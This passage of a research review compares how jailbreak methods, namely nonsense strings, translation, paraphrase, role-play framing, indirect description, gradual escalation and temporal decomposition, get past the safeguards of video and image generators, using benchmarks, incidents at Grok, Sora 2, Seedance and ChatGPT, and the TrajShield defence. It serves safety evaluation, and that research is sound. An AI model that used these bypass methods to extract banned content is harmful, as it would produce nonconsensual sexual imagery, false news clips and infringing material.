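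Ordinary paraphrases can also change how a filter rates a text. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested this on chatbot replies, not image prompts. They had a language model paraphrase the replies, and six guard models rated the originals and the paraphrases. Depending on the guard model, between 35.7% and 75.0% of the replies it had confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the replies confidently rated safe changed to unsafe.

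In 2026, Mustafa and colleagues reported that rewording prompts in everyday language succeeded up to 74.47% of the time on the image generators they tested.

Moderation models have improved since the JailbreakDiffBench tests, but the 2026 studies don't rerun its five methods against them. Jiang and colleagues tested newer guards on harmful requests for video with sound. For requests that combined text with a picture, SingGuard caught 96.3%, Qwen3Guard 66.3%, Nemotron 61.6% and Shieldstral 48.6%. SingGuard caught only 60.3% of requests that combined text with sound. All of these requests were harmful, so the figures don't measure how many harmless ones each guard would block.

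Newer image checkers still struggle with pictures that are harmful because of how people could use them. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 500 such pictures, including forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures, and on 200 harmless pictures in similar formats. Five dedicated image checkers caught between 1.6% and 44.0% of the harmful pictures when they saw only the picture. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% with a general safety policy, and 90.8% when the researchers had it check separate conditions for each kind of harmful use.

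LlavaGuard caught only 1.6% of the harmful pictures here, compared with 44.9% in JailbreakDiffBench. A checker's catch rate on one kind of harm can thus be a poor guide to its rate on another. Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% when given only the picture and 43.0% when given the prompt as well, so some of the evidence of harm was in the text.

Most of these checkers, including GPT-5.4, blocked none of the 200 harmless pictures. With a sample that small, their actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would wrongly block nearly 15,000 of the 990,000 harmless requests in the earlier example.

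High scores on ordinary harmful prompts don't show how well newer safeguards handle reworded ones. *InGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard that works inside the image generator and reports safety rates of 97.9% to 98.8% on a benchmark of 10,000 prompts. The safeguard also affected harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than an external guard did. Its developers wrote the test prompts by working backwards from real pictures, and they list resistance to adversarial rewriting and an extension to video as next steps.

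## Controlled tests on video generators

In Jin and colleagues' image tests, indirect descriptions got past the filters far more often than nonsense strings did, but most of the resulting pictures were harmless. Researchers have run fewer tests on video generators, often on commercial services whose filters they couldn't inspect. Some of these tests report a success rate for similar undisguised requests, which the image tests did not.

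### The first benchmark

The final version of T2VSafetyBench contains 5,151 prompts. Miao and colleagues took some from existing collections and wrote others to match unsafe pictures, for a total of 2,841. They had GPT-4 write another 1,558 and produced the remaining 752 with three existing jailbreak methods for image generators.

The largest collection was VidProM, with 1.67 million prompts from real users of video generators. Miao and colleagues considered only the prompts that a text classifier rated at least 80% likely to be unsafe, then reviewed those by hand and kept 1,787. This selection favours openly worded requests over indirect descriptions, so the benchmark's real prompts are weak evidence of how people disguise requests.

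For the main test, they gave 689 of the prompts to nine models and made one clip per prompt. The table gives the share of clips that human volunteers rated unsafe, on average and in three of the 14 categories.

| Model | All categories | Pornography | Violence | Dynamic variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora 1.1 | 61.9% | 44.7% | 88.9% | 94.3% |
| Pika 1.5 | 51.2% | 29.4% | 71.1% | 77.1% |
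| Stable Video Diffusion | 50.5% | 0.0% | 62.2% | 48.6% |
| Ying | 41.3% | 5.9% | 20.0% | 54.3% |
| Luma | 39.1% | 7.1% | 20.0% | 37.1% |
| Gen3 | 37.9% | 0.0% | 37.8% | 22.9% |
| Vidu | 35.2% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 42.9% |
| Kling | 27.2% | 4.7% | 31.1% | 31.4% |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.2 | 18.9% | 19.7% | 24.3% | 17.1% |

Open-Sora and Open-Sora-Plan, the models at the top and bottom of the table, are both openly available. Miao and colleagues attribute Open-Sora-Plan's low score to weak generation. When someone asked it for a public figure, for example, the person in the clip was often unrecognisable. Better filtering is an unlikely explanation, because neither model could detect sexual content.

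Miao and colleagues concluded that risks would grow as generators improved, especially for harm that unfolds over time, but their evidence for this changed a great deal between versions of their benchmark. In the earlier version, Open-Sora 1.1 produced unsafe clips for 3.2% of temporal prompts and Pika for 90.6%, which they attributed to Pika's greater skill with movement and transformation. In the final version, after they had revised the prompts and categories, the same release of Open-Sora scored between 36.1% and 94.3% in the three temporal categories, higher than Pika in each. Results this sensitive to the choice of prompts can't establish how capability affects temporal risk.

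### Text filters and output checkers

The earlier version is still useful because its four main models had different safeguards. According to Miao and colleagues, Pika filtered the text of the prompt, Gen2 checked the finished video, Stable Video Diffusion did both, and Open-Sora did neither. Volunteers rated these shares of the clips unsafe:

| Category | Pika (text filter) | Gen2 (output checker) | Stable Video Diffusion (both) | Open-Sora (neither) |
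|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 30.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 49.8% |
| Borderline pornography | 51.3% | 31.1% | 5.7% | 24.1% |
| Violence | 65.6% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 95.2% |
| Political sensitivity | 14.3% | 67.2% | 49.6% | 24.5% |

Gen2 blocked nearly all explicit pornography but let through much of the sexual innuendo and most of the political material. Pika blocked more of the political material because its filter recognised politically sensitive keywords. Nudity is easy to recognise on screen, but political content often depends on names and events, which are easier to spot in a prompt than in a picture.

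These were four different generators, so the safeguards aren't the only possible cause of the differences. Gen2 also produced almost no gore, and its clips contained no blood. Miao and colleagues suspect this came from training rather than the output checker.

An appendix compares GPT-4's prompts with the three jailbreak methods, for pornography only. Two of the methods add nonsense strings, and the third has a language model reword the request. The figures again come from human ratings.

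| Prompts | Pika | Gen2 | Stable Video Diffusion | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Nonsense strings, first method | 30.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.2% |
| Nonsense strings, second method | 21.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| Rewording by a language model | 31.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.5% |

The disguised prompts did better than GPT-4's prompts on Pika, which filtered only text. On the two models that checked the output, volunteers found no pornography with any kind of prompt. On Open-Sora, which had no filter, the disguised prompts did much worse.

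Miao and colleagues attribute the Open-Sora result to the nonsense strings, which the model couldn't understand. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reworded prompts also did about half as well as GPT-4's. Rewording may have removed some of the sexual content. The methods may also have started from different requests, since the comparison wasn't matched prompt by prompt.

The samples were tiny, since the percentages fit totals of only 13 to 16 clips per method. On Pika, that would mean the three jailbreak methods together succeeded 12 times out of 43, against one out of 16 for GPT-4's prompts. Chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. On Open-Sora, the totals would be 15 out of 43 against 12 out of 16, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. There is therefore stronger evidence that disguising prompts lowered success on Open-Sora,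 which is unfiltered, than that it raised success on Pika, which is filtered. The appendix has no separate results for prompts from real users.

### Translation and optimised strings

Ma and colleagues published SafeGen-Bench in June 2026 but tested older models, such as Kling 1.0 and Gen-3 Turbo. For their jailbreak tests, they gave three open models a starting picture along with the text. They translated the prompts into Chinese or altered them with Ring-A-Bell's optimised strings.

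The tests left out the complex jailbreak templates used in earlier research because the video models followed instructions too poorly. This probably excluded the long pretend scenarios common in chatbot tests. Newer models follow instructions better, so the reason for leaving the templates out may no longer hold.

In the table, the first number in each pair measures how well the video matched the original text, and the second measures how harmful it was. Both run from 0 to 100.

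| Category | Model | Plain | Chinese | Optimised strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | I2VGen-XL | 51.9 / 37.2 | 46.3 / 28.8 | 46.9 / 31.3 |
| Self-harm | CogVideoX | 70.0 / 70.8 | 60.6 / 32.0 | 66.3 / 40.5 |
| Self-harm | Open-Sora-Plan | 65.6 / 36.4 | 67.5 / 37.7 | 60.0 / 34.4 |
| Misinformation | I2VGen-XL | 35.0 / 9.2 | 24.4 / 1.1 | 36.3 / 12.0 |
| Misinformation | CogVideoX | 53.8 / 30.6 | 21.3 / 1.3 | 28.8 / 15.9 |
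| Misinformation | Open-Sora-Plan | 51.3 / 20.6 | 28.8 / 16.4 | 40.0 / 13.6 |

Like translation, the optimised strings lowered the match between video and request in five of six comparisons. In all 12 comparisons, the harm score moved in the same direction as the match, as the mismatch argument predicts. It fell in ten and rose in the two where the match improved slightly.

Disguising the self-harm prompts helped them get past a text filter. Llama Guard caught 35% of the plain prompts, but only 9% of the translations and 13% of the optimised strings. It caught none of the misinformation prompts, whether plain or disguised.

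The two effects can be combined in a rough estimate. Suppose a service put Llama Guard in front of each model and counted every blocked prompt as harmless. If the filter were equally likely to block a prompt whether its video would have been mild or severe, the average harm scores for self-harm would be:

| Model | Plain | Chinese | Optimised strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2VGen-XL | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.2 |
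| CogVideoX | 46.0 | 29.1 | 35.2 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 23.7 | 34.3 | 29.9 |

With the same filter and the same prompts, translation raises the harm score by almost half on Open-Sora-Plan and cuts it by more than a third on CogVideoX. The danger of a disguise therefore depends on the generator as well as the filter's catch rate. The starting pictures were the same in every version and may have supplied some content that the altered text had lost, so the disguises might have done worse in a test with text alone.

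### When a disguise helps

In *VMDT*, a benchmark that covers several kinds of trustworthiness, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison of plain and disguised requests on text-to-video models. They wrote plain harmful requests in 13 categories, then had GPT-4o rephrase each one to look harmless, for instance by placing it in a fictional story. They checked by hand that the harmful intent remained. The test used 780 prompts in all, and GPT-4o judged ten frames from each clip.

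| Model | Plain: got through | Plain: harmful clip | Disguised: got through | Disguised: harmful clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 100% | 34% | 100% | 14% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 100% | 45% | 100% | 26% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 100% | 46% | 100% | 21% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 100% | 46% | 100% | 19% |
| Pika 2.2 | 95% | 52% | 100% | 28% |
| Luma | 58% | 19% | 92% | 14% |
| Nova Reel | 19% | 8% | 54% | 11% |

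The first four models had no filters, so their results show how much disguising the prompts reduced harmful output. The disguised prompts produced 41% to 58% as many harmful clips as the plain ones. Potter and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' difficulty with more complicated descriptions. The rephrased prompts may also have implied less harm than the researchers intended. And because GPT-4o was given the prompt along with the frames, an innocent-sounding story could have made it less likely to rate the same footage as harmful.

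On the filtered services, a disguise has to gain more in access than it loses in content. With *b* as the bypass rate and *h* as the share of delivered clips that are harmful, a disguise raises the attack success rate, *b* × *h*, only if

*b*(disguised) / *b*(plain) > *h*(plain) / *h*(disguised)

On Luma, disguised prompts were 1.6 times as likely to get through, but the share of delivered clips that were harmful fell by a factor of 2.2, from 33% to 15%, so a smaller share of prompts produced harmful clips. On Amazon's Nova Reel, disguised prompts were 2.8 times as likely to get through, while the harmful share of clips fell by a factor of 2.1, so the share of prompts that produced harmful clips rose from 8% to 11%. With about 390 prompts of each kind, a rise that small could be chance.

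The share of prompts that get through can't exceed 100%, so a disguise can multiply it by at most 1/*b*(plain), where *b*(plain) is the share of plain requests that get through. This limit is 1.05 on Pika, which let through 95% of plain requests, and 5.3 on Nova Reel. The limit is higher for stricter filters, but that doesn't make them less safe. Even with disguised prompts, Nova Reel had the lowest rate of harmful clips of the seven models.

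Jiang and colleagues' results for LTX-2 and Seedance 2.0, described earlier, follow a similar pattern.

### Plain requests on newer services

Zou and colleagues tested six more recent services in May 2026, before adding a defence of their own. They used 700 prompts that hadn't been through a jailbreak method, 50 from each of T2VSafetyBench's 14 categories. An AI judge decided whether each clip showed the intended kind of harm.

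| Service | Average success rate | Lowest category | Highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.1 | 51.43% | Copyright, 12% | Gore, 92% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 68.86% | Public figures, 22% | Gore, 98% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.86% | Public figures, 24% | Gore, 100% |
| Pixverse 5.5 | 70.00% | Copyright, 30% | Violence, 94% |
| Veo 3.1 | 70.29% | Copyright, 12% | Gore and illegal activities, 92% |
| Sora 2 | 90.71% | Copyright, 74% | Gore, 100% |

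The paper's text attributes the 90.71% rate to Kling, but both results tables list it under Sora 2, and the per-category figures confirm the tables. People also rated clips from three of the services, and their average ratings were within about one percentage point of the AI judge's, so a lenient judge doesn't explain the high rates.

On average, plain requests for harmful content succeeded more than half the time on every service, so users often had no need to disguise them. One reason may be that the benchmark and the services define harm differently. Miao and colleagues' violence category covers any depiction of physical aggression, so a fight scene that a service allows in fiction still counts as a success. The services did best on copyright and public figures, where a company may have a legal reason to refuse and a filter can look for names.

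The Sora 2 result is still hard to reconcile with other evidence. In OpenAI's own tests, Sora 2's safeguards caught at least 95% of unsafe videos in every reported category. If Zou and colleagues counted refusals as failures, Sora 2 refused at most 9.29% of their prompts. Yet it refused 42.0% of the requests in *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether video models can predict accidents, such as hot oil splattering when a robot drops frozen food into it. Those requests included a starting picture, which may have triggered some refusals, but they were much milder than requests for pornography or gore.

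A possible explanation is that Zou and colleagues left refused requests out of the calculation. They describe their success rate as a measure of whether "generated videos" contain the intended harm, and a refused request generates no video. If they did exclude refusals, the 90.71% would cover only the clips Sora 2 delivered, and the share of all requests that succeeded could be much lower. They may also have retried refused prompts or reached the model through a route with fewer checks.

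The success rate for plain requests also depended heavily on the choice of prompts, even on one service in one month. When Zou and colleagues tried 50 prompts from SafeWatch, a collection based on real-world unsafe videos, Seedance's success rate fell from 69.86% to 48.00% and Hailuo's from 68.86% to 44.00%. No other service had a higher rate than these two on that set. With only 50 prompts, each figure could be off by about 14 percentage points, but both drops are larger than that.

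### How much disguise adds

Zou and colleagues also ran four jailbreak methods on the six services. Two of the methods exploit temporal structure, so the harm depends on how a video's scenes or events fit together. On Sora 2, these two reached 93.29% and 95.14%, compared with 90.71% for plain prompts.

If each method used 700 prompts, the plain requests succeeded 635 times and the two temporal attacks 653 and 666 times. The first attack's 18 extra successes could be chance, but the second attack's 31 probably aren't. The second attack gained 4.43 percentage points out of a possible 9.29, and failures fell from 65 to 34. Still, the disguise makes little practical difference for a service that already delivers harmful clips for nine in ten plain requests.

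Zou and colleagues report that their defence cut the stronger temporal attack's success rate on Kling by over 75%, to 18.14%. Without the defence, the attack must therefore have succeeded more than 72% of the time, at least 21 percentage points above the rate for plain prompts. The attack added much more on Kling than on Sora 2, where plain prompts failed less often, which fits the limit described above.

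These gains may understate the effect of disguising a prompt, for two reasons. If refused requests were left out, the comparison misses the main benefit of a disguise, which is avoiding refusal, and reflects only how often the delivered clips were harmful. Some of the plain prompts may also have been indirect already, since some of T2VSafetyBench's prompts rely on innuendo, and this would make the added disguise seem less effective.

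Nonsense strings from Ring-A-Bell did relatively poorly on every service except Sora 2. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that such changes can't reliably get past the safeguards. Miao and colleagues' explanation for Open-Sora fits equally well, which is that the strings may have got through but had no meaning the generator could use. Ring-A-Bell tunes its strings to a particular text encoder, so they may not carry the banned meaning in a service that uses a different one. A success rate alone can't show whether the filters blocked the strings or the generator failed to interpret them. The difference matters because, in the second case, an upgrade to the generator could make the same strings effective.

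### Role-play and the missing comparison

Role-play is the only one of the four types that nobody appears to have tested on its own against matched plain requests on a video model. Potter and colleagues' disguised prompts include fictional settings, but GPT-4o also reworded the requests, so the effect of the fiction can't be separated from that of the new wording.

*AssurAI*, a Korean safety dataset (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to providing a separate result. In a pilot test on Veo 2.0, an AI judge scored one frame from each clip on a scale from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe).

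| Kind of prompt | Average safety score | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 4.06 | 274 |
| Expert persona | 3.79 | 34 |
| Role-play persona | 2.44 | 16 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1.88 | 17 |

Veo's safety score was much lower for role-play prompts, but role-play may not be the cause, because the different kinds of prompt didn't contain the same requests. The prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored lowest of all, although asking a video generator to reason step by step is unlikely to weaken its safeguards. Those prompts probably described riskier scenes, and the same may be true of the 16 role-play prompts. Prompts that used an expert persona also involved pretence, but they scored close to the plain questions. Lim and colleagues left blocked prompts out of these averages, so the scores don't measure whether role-play helped a request get through. They describe the results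 as exploratory.

Only one small test isolates the effect of paraphrase, and in it Cao and colleagues' reworded prompts did no better than the originals. Lai and colleagues provide some incidental evidence. When Sora 2 refused their accident scenes, they retried and, for 214 of the 909 scenes, reworded the request in neutral language without changing its meaning. They eventually collected eight videos for every scene. Rewording can therefore help with requests that a service refuses by mistake, although the extra tries may account for some of the success. They weren't seeking banned content, which an output checker might have stopped however the request was worded.

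Veo 3.1 rewrites every prompt, and users can't turn this off. If a tester sends it two paraphrases, they may be nearly identical after rewriting. The same problem affects any test of wording on a service that rewrites prompts.

No 2026 study appears to compare all four types on the same requests. Zou and colleagues come closest. They included nonsense strings, decomposed requests and temporal attacks, but not role-play or simple paraphrase. A fair comparison would rewrite each plain request in all four ways and give every version the same number of tries on the same model, first without a filter and then with one. The unfiltered run would measure how much banned content each disguise loses, and the filtered run would measure how many more prompts it gets past the filter.

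## Evidence from services in public use

Reports on live services come from journalists, security firms, campaign groups, rights holders and the companies that run the services. They cover the safeguards in public use, but most omit failed attempts and many omit the wording of the prompts. Several of the best-documented cases involve still images rather than video.

One banned clip shows that a service can fail, but not how often, because a success rate needs the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. If a tester publishes three clips of red balloons from the balloon service, the clips might have come from four prompts, a rate of 75%, or from 3,000, a rate of 0.1%. A rising count of failures can also mislead. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, a guide from the industry group Tech Coalition, points out that a company may report more harmful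 outputs because it has expanded its testing or improved its detection.

Not every such clip comes from a jailbreak. The user may have asked for it plainly, and the service may have had no rule against the content, or a rule that it didn't enforce.

### Grok Imagine before and after its restrictions

Grok Imagine is the image and video generator of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that people can use through the social network X. In its early failures, users did not have to disguise their prompts. RAINN's *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* quotes Jess Weatherbed, a reporter for The Verge, who got topless videos of a famous singer the first time she used the tool, in August 2025, without asking for nudity.

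In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's account on X to undress women and children in real photos. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, based on separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The requests it describes were plain, so the images are evidence of missing or weak safeguards, not of jailbreaks. The estimates count images rather than requests, so they don't show what share of requests Grok fulfilled.

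Whether Grok's users had to bypass any safeguards is now an issue in court. Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies on November 23, 2026 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that now speaks for Grok, replied that it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. If the states are right, many users needed no jailbreak, whereas the company puts more of the blame on people who abused the service. Each account could be true of a different period, because xAI added restrictions in January 2026.

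It did so under threat of regional bans, according to Social Media Today's *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (2026), and also limited image generation to paying users. The changes stopped some of the more obvious requests but not "creative prompting", according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. That phrase could cover any of the four types. A Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), says more specifically that users had learned to replace direct requests for intimate scenes with veiled descriptions, which would make these prompts examples of indirect description.

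In June 2026, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public Grok Imagine links and found that dozens led to sexualised images and videos, including some made without the subject's consent. The people depicted included celebrities and a member of the US Congress. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly. The prompts behind the links are unknown.

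News outlets drew different conclusions from these links. Social Media Today wrote that Grok was still generating deepfakes, while Clubic wrote that it was still hosting them, as did IBTimes UK in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The difference matters because a link that works in June may lead to an image made before the January restrictions. Users had shared some of the links on X in the days before WIRED's report, but that doesn't show when the images were made. Dozens of links out of hundreds is also not a success rate, because a refused request leaves no image to link to.

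InternetUA reported that after WIRED contacted the company, some of the material became unavailable and X deleted some posts. Deleting images limits the harm they do but doesn't change what the model can generate from later prompts. In preliminary findings on xAI, Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

Grok's rules are also unusually hard to enforce with a filter. Musk had said that Grok could allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film, so a filter that blocked all nudity would block permitted content. The service has to determine whether a picture shows a real person and whether that person agreed to it. The picture might help show whether the person is real, but it contains no evidence of consent.

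### False news reports on Sora 2

The most detailed journalistic test of a live video service was on Sora 2, shortly after its launch. NewsGuard, which tracks false claims online, tried to make videos of 20 claims that had recently spread, excluding any that centred on named public officials. The first prompt for each claim stated it openly (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). If Sora refused, the analysts reworded the prompt up to twice, either by asking for a news report about the claim, which is closest to role-play, or by replacing words that might trigger a filter, which is paraphrase.

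| Result | Claims | Type of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Video on the first attempt | 11 | Plain request |
| Video after rewording | 5 | Role-play or paraphrase |
| No video from any version | 4 | All versions failed |

Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims (80%), and 11 of those needed no disguise. It is debatable whether those 11 plain requests broke a rule in effect. OpenAI's usage policies prohibited misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, which concerns how someone uses a clip. But Sora also rejected nine of the 20 first prompts as possible violations of its content policies, so it enforced some rule before delivering a video. Rubinson and Chomnalez couldn't tell why it accepted some claims and refused others. Of the four claims it never accepted, two were about medicine and two were about political violence.

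Those nine refusals, 45% of the plain requests, also fit the suspicion that Zou and colleagues left refusals out of their success rate for Sora 2. But they used different requests, and OpenAI may have changed the service in the seven months between the tests.

Rewording got five of the nine refused claims through. The analysts didn't resend any refused prompt unchanged, so some of the five might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Rubinson and Chomnalez give one combined figure for role-play and paraphrase, so the two can't be compared. Asking for a news report also changes the video, because a presenter can state the claim without the clip showing the event. A checker that looks only at frames would miss a false claim that is only spoken.

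The analysts also tested Sora's ban on public figures. Sora blocked prompts that named the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but on October 10, 2025 an indirect description, which gave his role but not his name, produced videos of a man who resembled him. The same prompt failed on several accounts on October 15 and 16, and similar attempts for Donald Trump and Elon Musk failed too. OpenAI had probably changed a safeguard in the meantime, since chance is less likely to explain repeated failures on different accounts than a single failure. Outsiders can't tell whether the change was to the prompt filter, the rewriter or the output checker.

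A refusal in a test is weak evidence that other users can't get the same content. Sora refused every tested version of a false claim that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed left-leaning protesters. Yet Rubinson and Chomnalez identified three Sora videos that had spread widely that month, presented as evidence of police pepper-spraying antifa protesters. Nobody outside OpenAI can say what prompts produced them.

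OpenAI's reply mostly concerned measures that apply after a video is generated. A spokesperson pointed to watermarks, C2PA metadata and internal tools for tracing videos back to Sora, and said the company acted when it detected misuse. The analysts removed a watermark in about four minutes with a free online tool, and OpenAI didn't address their question about how easy that was.

NewsGuard gave Google's image model Nano Banana Pro 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025, and the model made a picture for every one on the first attempt. These results are not evidence about jailbreaks, because the model never refused. They suggest that Google had no effective rule against depicting false claims of this kind, at least in that product. The documented incidents for Google mostly involve its image tools, and there appears to be no comparable public test of false news clips on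 Veo, its video model.

### Copyrighted characters on Seedance

Complaints about Seedance 2.0, the video model from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, were about copyright. Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters in February 2026, and their trade body, the Motion Picture Association, then sent its own, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The association accused Seedance of producing content that closely replicated its members' distinctive characters.

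The type of prompt is unknown here, because the complaint is based on clips that investigators found on social media. Users may have typed the characters' names, which would mean the service had no effective rule against those names. They may also have described the characters or uploaded pictures of them. ByteDance said that it respected intellectual property and was adding safeguards. The association replied that it needed "far more than general statements" and was still finding infringing clips in its review. As with the Grok links, a clip found after a company promises a fix doesn't prove that the fix failed unless the clip is known to have been made after the fix.

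By late March, ByteDance was releasing Seedance more widely with new safeguards. The Next Web (2026) cited testing by industry observers in which creative prompts still produced characters that evoked a real person or a copyrighted figure. The prompts probably described these characters indirectly, but the report is second-hand and gives no count of attempts. It is also unclear whether every lookalike broke a rule, because resemblance is a matter of degree. A filter can match a name exactly, but the company has to decide how much resemblance to allow.

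Seedance's safeguards may depend on where someone uses the model. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, blocks uploaded pictures of real faces and copyrighted characters. ByteDance also sold the model through APIs and other companies' websites. Two testers using the same model could therefore reach different conclusions about its safety, so a report on Seedance needs to specify how the model was accessed as well as which version was tested.

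### Repeated fixes to image generators

Incidents involving ChatGPT's image generator show how a fix aimed at one prompt can leave other prompts working. On January 1, 2026, Mindgard, a British security company, found a way to produce sexualised images of fictional and real people. It told OpenAI on January 28 and published its findings on February 19, according to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). Malwarebytes, another security company, describes an approach that first presented the nudity as tasteful and then made it more explicit over several steps. This approach combines something close to role-play with gradual escalation.

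In a second case, which began in May, Mindgard adapted a popular joke prompt and got violent and sexually explicit images from ChatGPT. The researchers told OpenAI and received only an automated reply, according to MyJoyOnline, which carried the BBC's report. They believed that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they found the block easy to get round. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it. The researchers maintained that small changes of wording could still produce disturbing images, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026).

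Blocking a single prompt, like filtering keywords, doesn't stop paraphrases of it. Malwarebytes notes that neither OpenAI's text classifiers nor its check on the finished picture stopped these images. Indirect wording might explain why the text classifiers missed the request, but the failure of the image check is harder to explain, because graphic violence should be visible in the picture. The checker may have misjudged the images, or OpenAI may have set its threshold too high. The incident reports don't show which happened.

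In July, Mindgard found that the same prompt worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content. Indirect description is therefore the closest type, although the model seems to have supplied most of the content itself. The prompt's success on two companies' services suggests that the weakness isn't specific to either company's word list. But Mindgard also found that Grok would produce nude or bloody images with little or no instruction, so Grok may have had few safeguards for the prompt to bypass.

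OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safeguards had the same foundations as those of Images 2.0, with additions for new risks. In October, the Swiss news site Watson reported that researchers had got past the filters OpenAI and Google use to prevent nude images, and that newer models were said to be even more vulnerable (Kern, 2026, *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*). The report doesn't establish which type of prompt was responsible.

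A newer model could be more vulnerable because it correctly interprets indirect descriptions that an older one got wrong, as the mismatch argument predicts, or because it depicts nudity more convincingly once a prompt gets through. The company may also have relaxed its rules to allow more artistic material. To separate these causes, testers would need to send the same prompts to both versions the same number of times and record refusals separately from harmless pictures.

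A small test by the Guardian in October 2026 compared a direct request with an indirect one. The newspaper asked chatbots to remove the headscarf from an AI-generated picture of a Muslim woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so when asked directly, so no jailbreak was involved. Gemini refused, saying it couldn't make such changes to photos of real people without their consent. It then produced a picture of her without the headscarf after a request about her general appearance that didn't mention it, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). The refused direct request makes this an unusually clear example of indirect description, but it is only one picture and one pair of requests. OpenAI, Google and xAI declined to comment to the Guardian.

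In an April 2026 study, Mustafa and colleagues made 150 attempts with each strategy on live image systems. They reported that artistic, educational and lifestyle framing succeeded 49% to 69% of the time, and substituted descriptions 69% to 74%. However, the paper's list of tested systems doesn't match its results table, so it isn't entirely clear which services these rates describe.

### Harmless requests that services refuse

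Companies under pressure to fix a failure may also block more harmless requests, but there is little reliable public evidence of this. A user in the lingerie and sleepwear industry complained in a post on Google's developer forum, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, that the model had begun to reject fashion pictures it used to make. In a follow-up post, *Nano Banana Pro*, the user wrote that the problem had continued for weeks and affected even neutral product displays.

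This is one customer's account, without a count of requests or confirmation from Google that it had tightened a filter. Lingerie is also close to the boundary of what many services allow, so Google could have changed its rule on purpose. Sora 2 refused many of Lai and colleagues' accident scenes, which is stronger evidence that services block harmless requests, but the researchers had no earlier measurement to show whether a fix caused the refusals. A company could check for this effect by running the same harmless prompts before and after each change to its safeguards.

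## Defence experiments: which safeguard stops which type

Defence experiments can show which safeguard a prompt got past, because researchers add or remove one safeguard and send the same prompts again. Reports from live services rarely show this. If a keyword list stops few prompts and a defence that predicts the action in the video stops many, the harm probably came less from particular words than from the events the prompts described. The strength of that conclusion depends on which prompts the researchers chose.

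### Predicting how a scene will unfold

Zou and colleagues' defence, TrajShield, works on the prompt before the service generates anything. It uses a language model (DeepSeek-V3 in the main tests) and needs no access to the video model's internals. Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with an example of two men in a heated argument in a car park.

The language model first separates the scene (the men, the car park and the visual style) from the action. It then expands the action into a sequence with a beginning, a middle and an end. The prompt includes only an argument, so the model adds what is likely to follow, such as aggressive gestures and then physical contact. It also summarises what the user wants, in this case a tense confrontation.

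It then gives each stage three scores between 0 and 1:

- Content risk is high if the stage is harmful on its own.
- Transition risk is high if the change from the previous stage is an escalation towards harm, even if neither stage is harmful alone.
- Prospective risk is high if the scene would end in harm if it continued.

The overall risk *r*ₖ of stage *k* is the highest of the three scores. The defence looks for the earliest stage, *t*ᵣ, whose risk exceeds a threshold τ:

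*t*ᵣ = min {*k* : *r*ₖ > τ}

Suppose, with invented scores, that the threshold is 0.5.

| Stage | Content | Transition | Prospective | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The men argue | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| They make aggressive gestures | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| One hits the other | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The middle stage is the first to exceed the threshold. Its average score is only 0.47, so a defence that averaged the scores would have missed it.

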